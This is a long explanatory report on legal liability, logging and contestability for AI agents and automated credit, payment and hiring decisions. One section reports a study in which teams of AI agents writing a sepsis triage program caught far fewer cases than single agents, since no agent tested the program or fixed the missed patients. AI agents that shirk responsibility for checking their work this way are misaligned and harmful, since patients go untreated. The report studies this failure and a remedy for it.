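The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in force in 49 states, may let consumers reverse a purchase made by an AI agent. Stern and Greenwood read section 10(2) as allowing this if the agent gave the customer no means to prevent or correct an error, and contract terms cannot take this right away. On that reading, someone whose agent ordered 100 mugs instead of one could reverse the order. However, the section's wording covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as a typing mistake on a shop's website. A court would have to decide whether it also covers a mistake by the customer's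 own agent. Stern and Greenwood describe the law here as largely untested.

Ordinary contract law may help if the other side should have noticed the mistake. In one example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The customer has a much stronger case if the agent's message to the French hotel mentioned the conference in Texas. The customer needs the log entry containing that message, because without it the hotel appears to have accepted a normal booking.

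The largest unsettled question is who pays when users and agent providers disagree about what the agent had permission to do. According to the alert on Mondaq, courts will probably decide such cases one at a time, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. One reason to hold users responsible is that they chose the agent and benefit from its convenience. If they could return every purchase they regretted, merchants would bear the cost. On the other hand, users cannot inspect the agent, while the provider can test it, add confirmations and spread the cost of mistakes over all its customers. The provider's responsibility seems clear when its agent disobeys an explicit instruction, but much less clear when the agent makes a poor choice within a loose one, such as booking a flight with a one-hour connection.

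### Strong customer authentication in the UK and EU

British and European payment rules link a payment to a person through a security check called strong customer authentication. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). They must also be aware of the amount and the payee. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer generally bears no loss from an unauthorised payment if their bank did not require this check.

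An agent cannot authenticate a payment with a fingerprint, and a user who authorises it in January cannot know the price or seller of a shirt it will buy in March. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* discusses several ways firms might comply with authentication rules. The user could authenticate once, and the agent could then use a token that reflects this check for later payments. Or the user could add certain merchants to a list of trusted payees, which exempts payments to them from further checks. Whether regulators accept such arrangements will depend on how much the user actually agreed to at the start.

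Even a valid check would show only that the user let the agent act. Solicitors Journal notes that no specific guidance covers liability when an agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misunderstands its instructions. It suggests that firms write contracts stating when an agent acts on a consumer's behalf and how the firms will share losses. These contracts could settle disputes between firms, but a consumer who had no part in negotiating them could bear the loss.

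### When the logs are missing

Sometimes an investigator has only the final text that several agents jointly produced, because someone pasted it into an email or removed the agents' names for privacy. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to build the names into the text. *Auditable Agents* relies on their recovery experiments.

Each agent has a secret key that makes its language model slightly more likely to produce certain words. A reader would not notice, but over a long passage the words form a pattern that matches only that key. An auditor with a register of all the keys scores each short stretch of text against every key and marks where the best match changes. In conversations among four to six agents, this method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models using the text alone assigned less than 33% correctly.

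Knowing who wrote a passage does not establish who made the mistake. The researchers tested ways of finding the agent at fault separately, on records of failed tasks in which people had already identified that agent. In the three procedures they used, the investigating model read the record all at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly narrowed the search to one half. The table gives the share of cases in which each procedure named the right agent.

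| Procedure | No tracing, names intact | No tracing, names removed | Tracing, names intact | Tracing, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 0.0% | 42.7% | 22.0% |

The scores near zero are unsurprising, since an investigator working from a record without names has none to choose from. Tracing recovers a useful part of what was lost, but it still identifies the wrong agent, or none, in at least three cases out of four. That accuracy might help a developer decide where to look first, but it is far too low for deciding who owes someone money. Even a full record does not make blame easy to assign, since the best procedure was right only slightly more than half the time with every name intact.

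The method also requires every agent to cooperate when it writes, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys the pattern. It suits payments especially badly. *TRACE* (2026) explains that patterns in an agent's wording are largely lost when its decisions become tool calls, and an agent cannot vary a payment's amount, payee or account number to leave a mark. Some researchers have started to hide identifiers in an agent's choice of actions instead, but often only one action makes sense. *TRACE* also warns that whoever holds the log may be able to strip out these identifiers. Signed mandates are a better basis for tracing payments, if somebody has kept them.

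### When a team of agents shares the work

A complete record may also fail to identify a single responsible agent, because the harm came from something none of them did. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same job to one AI agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

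The agents had to choose between saving money and catching sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent Claude models, and 5 points or less with two weaker ones. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A deployer therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from how well its model performs alone.

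The researchers had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviours. On this measure, the behaviours explain 84% of the gap. The researchers call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for bystanders each leaving it to someone else to help. This statistical analysis cannot fully establish cause. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

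The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety goals and make one programmer agent the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family, so the remedy may work differently with other models.

A lender might use one agent to collect payslips, another to score applicants and a third to write the letters. If refusals suddenly doubled, an auditor might find that each agent had done its own task correctly and that no step had broken a rule. The lender would be responsible, because it set up the team without giving any agent or employee the job of watching for such changes.

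### The moral crumple zone

A common mistake in assigning responsibility is to blame a person who had little control over what happened in a highly automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person absorbs blame in a way that protects the technology and the firm behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took much of the blame, although a light in the control room had misled them. It showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

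A person can be held responsible for a decision that an AI mostly made. A user who taps "approve" on a shopping agent's list of twelve shirts has made the only human decision in the purchase, and under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act even a user who approved nothing may have to pay. At a bank, the person held responsible may be an employee who confirms a model's refusals. An employee who confirms 400 refusals in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each.

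Better tracing can protect these people. A log could prove that the user told the agent not to buy, or that the employee saw only a score and a button. But tracing can also make the problem worse, because a person's signature is the easiest record to find. A mandate records exactly when a person approved, but the provider's decision to design a hurried approval screen may not be logged. Horizon recorded every shortfall against a particular branch, and so against a subpostmaster who could neither see nor correct the system's faults.

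To avoid this, a record of an approval has to include what the person saw, how long they had, and whether they could have refused or changed the decision. The rules for assigning loss must take that evidence into account. A user who can prove that they said "do not buy" gains little if the law assigns the loss based only on whether they gave the agent their card.

The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment had the power to change any part of the program. If a bank names an employee as responsible for its credit model but does not let that employee move the cutoff or switch the model off, its auditors can identify a responsible person, but that person is a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for decisions they could not control.

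## Who must keep the logs and who may read them

An employee blamed for a bank's credit model needs the bank's records to show how little control they had over it. Unless the law requires otherwise, the bank decides what to record, when to delete it and who may see it. The EU's AI Act will limit that freedom for some economic decisions from December 2027. Traders, brokers and lenders have had record-keeping duties for much longer.

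### What the AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep these logs. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, so a bank whose credit model runs on the provider's servers may hold few of them.

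Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for challenging a loan decision. If a bank refuses an applicant in January and she discovers in September that her credit file contains someone else's default, the log entry showing which figures the model used may already have been deleted.

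The logs must help detect risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) notes that Article 12 prescribes no format or specific fields for most systems. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists what those logs must contain, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results. No such list exists for credit scoring, so a bank could comply without logging the date of an applicant's income figure.

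Article 12 does not mention tampering either. An auditor can still compare an unprotected log with a payment service's records, so the Help Net Security article overstates its case when it argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. Its author is developing a product that signs agents' logs.

Banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs as part of the records they already maintain under financial services law. Their financial supervisor will usually enforce the AI Act against them as well.

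### Which economic uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The economic ones include scoring people's creditworthiness, setting prices for life and health insurance, deciding who gets public benefits, and recruiting or managing workers. The credit entry leaves out fraud detection and covers only individuals, so a model that scores companies for business loans is not on the list. Systems that set shop prices, price car insurance, pay invoices or order supplies are not on it either. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that most AI falls into the Act's minimal-risk category.

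A general shopping agent isn't high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify a system by its intended purpose, and buying shirts is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The agent's user has no logging duty either, because the Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal purposes. Since 2 August 2026, the provider has had to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). This disclosure may help a seller haggling with an agent, but it doesn't create a record of what the agent did.

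A lender cannot avoid these duties by splitting its system into parts. Under the draft guidelines, agents that collect payslips, score applicants and write refusal letters would count as one high-risk system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Having an employee confirm each refusal would not change the classification.

The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft sponsored, gives the example of software that flags anomalies in past lending decisions for a human reviewer. Systems that profile people do not qualify, so an ordinary credit model stays high-risk. Providers that claim the exemption must document their reasons and register the system. Since this summer they no longer have to publish those reasons, so an applicant who suspects that a lender has misused the exemption will find little evidence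 in the register.

### A later start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The EU delayed the duties because technical standards were not ready and several countries had not finished setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Those authorities were due to have their powers by August 2026, but they cannot yet penalise a bank for failing to keep the logs that Articles 19 and 26 require.

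Some systems may never have to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. CMS adds that once one unit is on the market, the provider can keep supplying the same design. A bank could therefore buy a credit model in November 2027, leave it unchanged and avoid the logging duties, while a competitor that bought a better model a year later would have to meet them. This gap should shrink as lenders replace their models to reflect changes in borrowers' behaviour. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

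### Two unfinished standards

Providers that follow a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, are presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. Two standards are meant to add detail to Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging AI systems, and EN 18229-1 connects it to the Act.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the first, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, and human interventions. VDE's summary of the draft also includes failed operations and retries, which would have helped with the shirt that an agent paid for twice. But the draft doesn't require a fixed schema, so two compliant logs could still be hard to compare.

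CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of EN 18229-1, treats the absence of an expected change as an event. On a generous reading, a payment that went ahead without the approval it needed would belong in the log. The draft also requires that, if a possible harm is irreversible, logs be kept until someone can identify and attribute it. Harm includes economic interference with a fundamental right, even if the person affected is unaware of it. A discriminatory refusal that made someone lose a house might therefore require logs to be kept for far more than six months. An ordinary $30 loss would probably not count.

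The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system worked as intended. This definition leaves out the people the decisions are about and does not cover finding out who authorised a decision. A bank could satisfy it with a log showing that its model behaved as designed, but an applicant who objects to the design would learn nothing useful from that log.

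Neither standard is available as a final European standard. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 was out for comment, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports one published harmonised standard, with the rest still in development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies the published one as EN 18286, which covers quality management. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, still offers only a draft of ISO/IEC 24970.

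CEN's catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date for EN 18229-1, six months before the duties begin. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual final vote if the consultation went well. In that case, comments from the consultation would not be addressed until the next version.

### Older duties in finance

Financial regulators have long required firms to keep records that someone else can inspect, often for much longer than the AI Act does.

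| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs under their control | Six months |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | High-frequency traders | Every order, including cancelled ones, in time order | Five years |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Customer orders, trades, ledgers and business messages | Three or six years, depending on the record |
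| Regulation B | US lenders | Loan applications, the information used to judge them, and the notice sent | Generally 25 months for consumers and 12 for businesses |

The EU trading rules also require a firm that trades by algorithm to record each material change to its software, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. The firm's order records carry a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. A supervisor investigating suspicious trades can therefore trace an order to a particular program and then to whoever approved its latest version. US regulators can follow orders from one firm to another through a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

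American brokers must keep their electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or, since 2023, in a system that logs every change and deletion so that the original can be recovered. The AI Act's logging articles contain no requirement this specific. But brokers usually run these systems themselves, so the rule offers less protection than sending hashes to an outside witness.

Even a longer retention period can end before the deadline to sue. In the United States, applicants have five years to sue a lender for credit discrimination, but the lender may discard most applications after 25 months unless it knows of an investigation or a lawsuit. An applicant who first hears in the third year that a bank has been rejecting people like her could still sue, but the bank may have discarded her file.

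US bank regulators also expect banks to document their models. In guidance issued in 2011, they asked for enough detail that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it worked and where it might fail. In April 2026 they replaced this with more flexible guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance still covers a conventional credit model, but not an AI agent that reads payslips and passes the figures on.

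### Who can see a log

Regulators have the widest access. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider must hand its logs to the competent authority on a reasoned request. The authority can also examine documentation and training data, but it can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have not been enough. Its staff must protect trade secrets, so a provider cannot refuse them access on grounds of secrecy. According to Orrick, the EU's AI Office generally supervises systems that an AI company builds on its own general-purpose model, and can inspect them remotely or on site.

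Courts can order one side in a lawsuit to produce logs. American courts allow fairly broad requests, but many European courts expect claimants to specify the documents they want, which is hard for someone who does not know what records the other side keeps. Judges can protect trade secrets by letting only lawyers and experts read the logs.

Outside auditors have no general right under the AI Act to inspect a deployer's logs. They depend on a contract, another law or the deployer's goodwill for access. According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 would allow third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and deletion. These precautions are sensible, but they still allow the deployer to refuse an auditor access.

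The people affected by a decision have the least access to its log. The AI Act will give some of them a right to an explanation but no right to the log. Under EU data protection law, a loan applicant can obtain a copy of her personal data, which should include the income figure and score that the bank holds. She normally cannot get other applicants' entries, which she would need to show unequal treatment.

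Firms often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a firm making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person affected by the decision may see. That person still has to bring a case.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a single log entry. An applicant who learns that she scored 610 against a cutoff of 620, on an income of $38,000, learns very little about the formula. But a competitor with 100,000 such entries might be able to train a model that imitates the bank's. It therefore makes sense to give each applicant her own entry and reserve bulk access for regulators and for auditors under a duty of confidence.

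### A disclosure rule that leaves out financial loss

The EU's new Product Liability Directive seems to give claimants more access to evidence. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, where necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A manufacturer with missing or damaging logs would have a strong reason to settle.

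But the claim must concern death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. Purely financial loss and discrimination by itself do not count. Someone whose agent wipes a folder of family photographs could use the directive, but the refused loan applicant and the owner of an unwanted shirt could not. A company that loses $50,000 through a misdirected payment could not use it either, because the loss is purely financial and only natural persons can claim.

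These claimants have to rely on contract, discrimination or data protection law, and on whatever disclosure their national courts allow. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI in other damages claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-studied law requiring outside audits of automated decisions. It covers software that substantially helps or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

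The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. *Null Compliance* reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). These are not necessarily compliance rates, because many of the employers may not have used a tool that the law covers. An employer decides for itself whether its software influences decisions enough to be covered. If it decides the software doesn't, it publishes nothing, and someone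 looking at its website cannot tell it from an employer that is breaking the law.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who worked under the law. The interviewees described trouble getting data and disagreement about who counted as an independent auditor. The researchers concluded that the city had not created an effective auditing regime.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied on complaints to find violations but had received only two in about two years. Applicants rarely know what software an employer uses, and when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone line, 75% of their calls about these tools never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential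 cases among the same companies.

This is strong evidence against letting employers decide whether the law covers them while officials wait for complaints. It is much weaker evidence about audits under a regulator that can inspect internal logs. The Comptroller's own audit worked quite well, since it found problems that the department had missed.

### When auditing becomes a ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often reassured people without much evidence that they improved anything. Britain had by then greatly expanded auditing in public services and business. Auditors could rarely check the work itself, so they checked whether an organisation had a system for checking its work. Organisations learned to produce the documents that auditors wanted, sometimes with little effect on the real work. In other cases, staff neglected that work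 in favour of whatever the auditors measured. When an audit missed a scandal, the usual response was to demand more auditing.

Audits of AI logs could easily end up checking whether the records are complete rather than whether anyone reviewed the decisions properly. A bank might show that one employee approved all 400 of a day's loan refusals, with a time and a signature for each. The auditor could confirm that every entry was complete without asking whether anyone can judge a loan application in a minute. The bank would pass, and it might then spend its money on tidier approval records instead of a second employee to review applications.

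The best reply comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For a random selection of factories, the researchers worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund, and have other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

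The experiment suggests that an audit is more likely to become a ritual when the audited firm chooses the auditor and nobody repeats the work. Local Law 144 has both weaknesses. A regulator could assign auditors to lenders and have a second team re-examine a sample of refusals from the logs. This would work well for factual questions, such as whether the bank used the right income figure. Power's criticism is harder to answer for questions that have no independent measurement, such as whether a cutoff of 620 is fair.

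### Logs as surveillance

More detailed logs also record more about people who have done nothing wrong. Entries showing how long employees spent on each refusal could prove that the bank gave them too little time, but managers could use the same entries to discipline the slowest workers. Customers also lose privacy if a log keeps their full conversations with a shopping agent.

Courts can also put logs to unexpected uses. In 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims by news publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. It later ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, although the users were not parties to the case. The privacy objection therefore applies even when a deployer has good intentions, because it may not control who eventually reads its records.

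A deployer can keep full conversations in a restricted store and redact addresses and irrelevant details before an auditor sees the log. It can also replace names with codes and keep the list matching names to codes separately, so that an applicant can still find her own entry.

Hashing alone is a poor way to redact a short value. If a log contains the hash of an annual income in whole dollars, a computer can hash every number up to a million in about a second and find the one that matches. The deployer can prevent this by joining a long random number to the income, hashing the two together, and storing both outside the log. Once the deployer deletes both, nobody can recover the income from the hash, but the chain of entries can still be verified.

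Different readers can also have different levels of access. For a credit model, the division might look like this.

| Reader | Could see | Would not see |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her own figures, their sources, her score, the cutoff and the result | Other applicants' entries |
| Employee handling her complaint | Her full file and any earlier human review | Unrelated applications |
| Outside auditor | Many coded entries, later repayments and the model for testing | Names and addresses, unless the test needs them |
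| Regulator | Everything that the investigation requires | Data unrelated to the investigation |
| Employee's line manager | Overall workload and error rates | Second-by-second records of one person |

The log should also record each time someone reads it. Otherwise a manager could browse an employee's approvals or a customer's purchases without leaving a trace, and the organization would have to trust people to follow the access restrictions.

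Deleting logs on a set date limits how long the remaining risk lasts. EU data protection law requires firms to delete personal data once they no longer need it, so a bank cannot keep everything forever in case of a dispute. The time limit for bringing a claim is a better guide to how long to keep logs than the AI Act's six months. A bank could delete conversation and timing data early, keep the fields behind each refusal until the limit expires, and suspend deletion of the records of any applicant who complains before then.

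## What a person needs to know to challenge a decision

A loan applicant who obtains her log entry can see her figures, her score and the cutoff, but she may still be unable to tell whether the refusal was a mistake. Many researchers favour adding a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the application that would have led to a different result. The bank might write, "We would have approved your loan if you had earned $3,000 more." Software can find such a change by trying variations on her application until the model's decision changes, so the bank doesn't have to explain how the model works.

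An applicant who earns $38,000 and learns that $41,000 would have been enough might work longer hours for a year and apply again. Huang and Grote cite an argument for recourse, that people can plan their lives only if they understand how institutions will treat them. A higher income may still not be enough, because changing one figure may change another. If she moves to a better-paid job, she will have spent less time with her employer, which may count against her in the model.

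A refusal letter that tells an applicant what income she needed, say $58,000, helps her much less if she thinks the refusal was wrong. Every cutoff has people just below it, and learning that she is one of them doesn't show that the bank misjudged her. If she already earned $58,000, she would realise that the bank had the wrong figure, but only because the letter happened to mention income.

### Three decisions about one applicant

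Freiesleben and colleagues judge a refusal by the bank's own standards. They assume the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and compare its decision with two versions of the correct decision.

The normatively correct decision depends on what would really happen. If y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not, it is

d* = y

where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. Nobody knows y on the day she applies, so the bank has to work with probabilities. Let x be her true details, such as income and debts, and let p(x) be the probability that someone with those details repays. The bank chooses a threshold τ according to how much risk it will accept. The epistemically correct decision is

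d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The bank doesn't know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the details in its files, x̃, which may contain errors. Its actual decision is therefore

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the bank requires an estimated 90% chance of repayment, and the applicant's score of 610 corresponds to 88%. If that estimate is right, 88 of every 100 people like her would repay, but the bank refuses all 100. All of these refusals are epistemically correct, even though 88 of them are normatively incorrect. A bank may accept this because one default can cost it as much as it earns on several good loans.

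Freiesleben and colleagues rank four claims that an applicant might try to prove, from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What it means for the loan | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true details call for approval at the bank's own threshold | Equally good models that disagree; wrong data |
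| Somewhere contestability | The bank would decide wrongly about someone with similar details | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar details | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Only the top two levels concern the applicant herself, so only they justify reversing the bank's refusal. By design, the scheme leaves out objections to the bank's standards, for example that 90% is too strict or that no bank should judge her by her neighbours.

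### Why common explanations fall short

A bank might refuse an applicant who earns $38,000 but say it would approve her if she earned $41,000. She might argue that two people with such similar finances should get the same answer. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval at $41,000. For example, her true probability of repayment might be 85% at the lower income and 86% at the higher one, while the model estimates 88% and 91%. With a threshold of 90%, the bank should refuse her at both incomes.

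LIME, another common method, gives the model many slight variations on a person's application and fits a straight line to the results. The line shows roughly whether each detail raises or lowers the applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained on German credit records. The model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382, and LIME also indicated that asking for more helped. A larger loan should not make someone a safer borrower, so some of the model's estimates must be wrong. But an estimate can be wrong without changing a decision. If the model puts someone's chance of repaying at 70% and the true figure is 60%, a bank that requires more than 70% should refuse either way.

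The researchers let this model fit its training data too closely. It correctly decided 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct in 70%. Such obvious conflicts may be rarer in models that banks use.

An anchor is a set of conditions that nearly always produces the same answer for similar applicants, such as a missed payment in the past year and a loan of more than three years. The applicant may reply with a rule of thumb that large savings should outweigh both. According to the paper, this kind of conflict also shows only that the model is wrong about some similar applicant, not necessarily her. The argument is weaker here because the paper's counterexample concerns a person who doesn't meet the conditions of the rule of thumb. If large savings were enough to justify approval and she had them, the refusal would be wrong in her own case. But she would struggle to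 prove such a rule, since heavy debts could outweigh the savings.

### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set its starting values. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same data, changes only choices of this kind, and keeps the accuracy requirement the same. Of these models, 65 refuse the applicant and 35 approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues measure the disagreement by the smaller share:

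θ̂ = min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35

If 35 of 100 models would approve an applicant and 65 would refuse her, and her details are correct, then at least 35% of the models are wrong about her, because 35 are wrong if the bank should refuse her and 65 are wrong if it should approve her. The bank has to test enough models to measure this minimum share. Two models picked at random would agree more than half the time, and the measured share would then be zero. Over many such pairs, it would average only about 23%.

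The 35% describes how often the training process produces a model that misjudges her, not the probability that the bank's particular model was wrong to refuse her. It also doesn't show whether the bank's model agreed with the majority. If 90 models approved her and the bank's was among the 10 that refused, θ̂ would fall to 0.10, although her complaint would be much stronger. The bank should therefore tell her how many models approved her and how many refused. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the evidence that can justify a reversal, but a split of 65 to 35 against her seems a better reason for human review than for automatic approval.

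To show a loan applicant whether other models would have decided her case differently, a bank needs more than her own log entry. It needs records of how it developed its model, including the training data, the selection process, and the settings, random numbers and accuracy of each model. It also needs to log each model's answer about her. The bank must pick the models at random and without looking at her application, or it could choose ones that agree with its decision.

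Supporting challenges costs money. The researchers reply that if a deployer cannot support them, perhaps it should not automate the decision. That is a demanding standard for a $500 loan, though a bank that compares many candidate models before choosing one could keep the others.

### Wrong data

Suppose the bank's file contains a default by another woman with the same name. The model estimates an 88% chance of repayment with the default and 94% without it. If the applicant can prove that the default is not hers, the bank should, by its own standards, approve the loan. It could refuse only by arguing that its model is unreliable, which would undermine the original decision too.

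Some errors would not change the decision. If the file has the wrong year for her last move, correcting it might raise the estimate from 88% to 88.3%, and the bank would still refuse her. To tell whether an error mattered, she needs a copy of her data and a way to find out what estimate the model would have produced from the correct figures, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. To provide this, the bank must log the source and date of each figure and still be able to run the old model.

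Monthly credit reporting complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025 (Goodwin, *Credit Reporting*, 2026). The most common complaints were about inaccurate information, though not every complaint reflects a real error.

Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in a person's records. Huang and Grote describe a bank that refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it included that ratio. Showing her the file would be easier and more reliable.

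### Facts the model did not consider

A model can use correct data and still leave out something important. Say that three late payments in 2024 bring the applicant's estimated chance of repaying down to 88%. Her employer had gone bankrupt owing her two months' wages, and she paid every bill as soon as she found another job, but the model has no field for this. If 95% of people with the same details and the same explanation would repay, the new evidence should reverse the refusal.

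Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem. They argue that if the bank knew the true probabilities with and without the extra facts, using those facts could never increase the expected number of wrong decisions. This holds if the bank approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but it can fail if the threshold is higher. For example, if 94 of 100 applicants with identical details would repay, a bank with a 90% threshold approves them all and makes six mistakes. If new facts then divide them into 50 who will certainly repay and 50 with an 88% chance, the bank refuses the second group and makes 44 mistakes, because 44 of those people would have repaid.

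The bank is still better off. A 90% threshold makes sense if one default costs as much as the profit on nine good loans. The six defaults therefore cost as much as the profit on 54 good loans, which is more than the bank loses on the 44 good loans it didn't make. So the case for considering more evidence is that it reduces the cost of the bank's mistakes, even though it doesn't always reduce the number of people refused who would have repaid.

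The bank has no model that covers every fact an applicant might raise. If an applicant paid late because her employer went bankrupt, she has to explain why that makes the late payments less worrying, and a person has to judge how much less. Applicants will also tend to send only facts that help them, so the bank needs to ask for supporting documents and treat their claims with some caution. Some wrong refusals will remain beyond challenge because no evidence could have predicted the event that would have let the applicant repay, such as a lottery win.

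For this kind of challenge, the log should list every detail the model used, so the applicant can see what the model left out. It should also record what she submitted afterwards and how the reviewer took that into account.

### How much evidence should trigger a review

Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They ask only for enough information to start a review, which is less than it would take to overturn the decision. Under their definition, an applicant needs to show a serious possibility of error. The odd German refusal could meet that standard, even though it doesn't establish which decision was wrong.

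Huang and Grote also treat discrimination as a ground for challenging an individual decision, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside as an ethical matter. If an employer's model would have offered a man an interview had he been white, Huang and Grote think this can be enough for him to demand a new decision, even if another year of experience would also have got him the interview.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed a decision. Many can be true of the same decision, and the employer chooses which one to disclose. It might tell a rejected applicant that a doctorate would have been enough. Explanations meant for recourse concern details that people can change, such as savings, so they are also unlikely to reveal discrimination, which is usually based on characteristics people cannot change.

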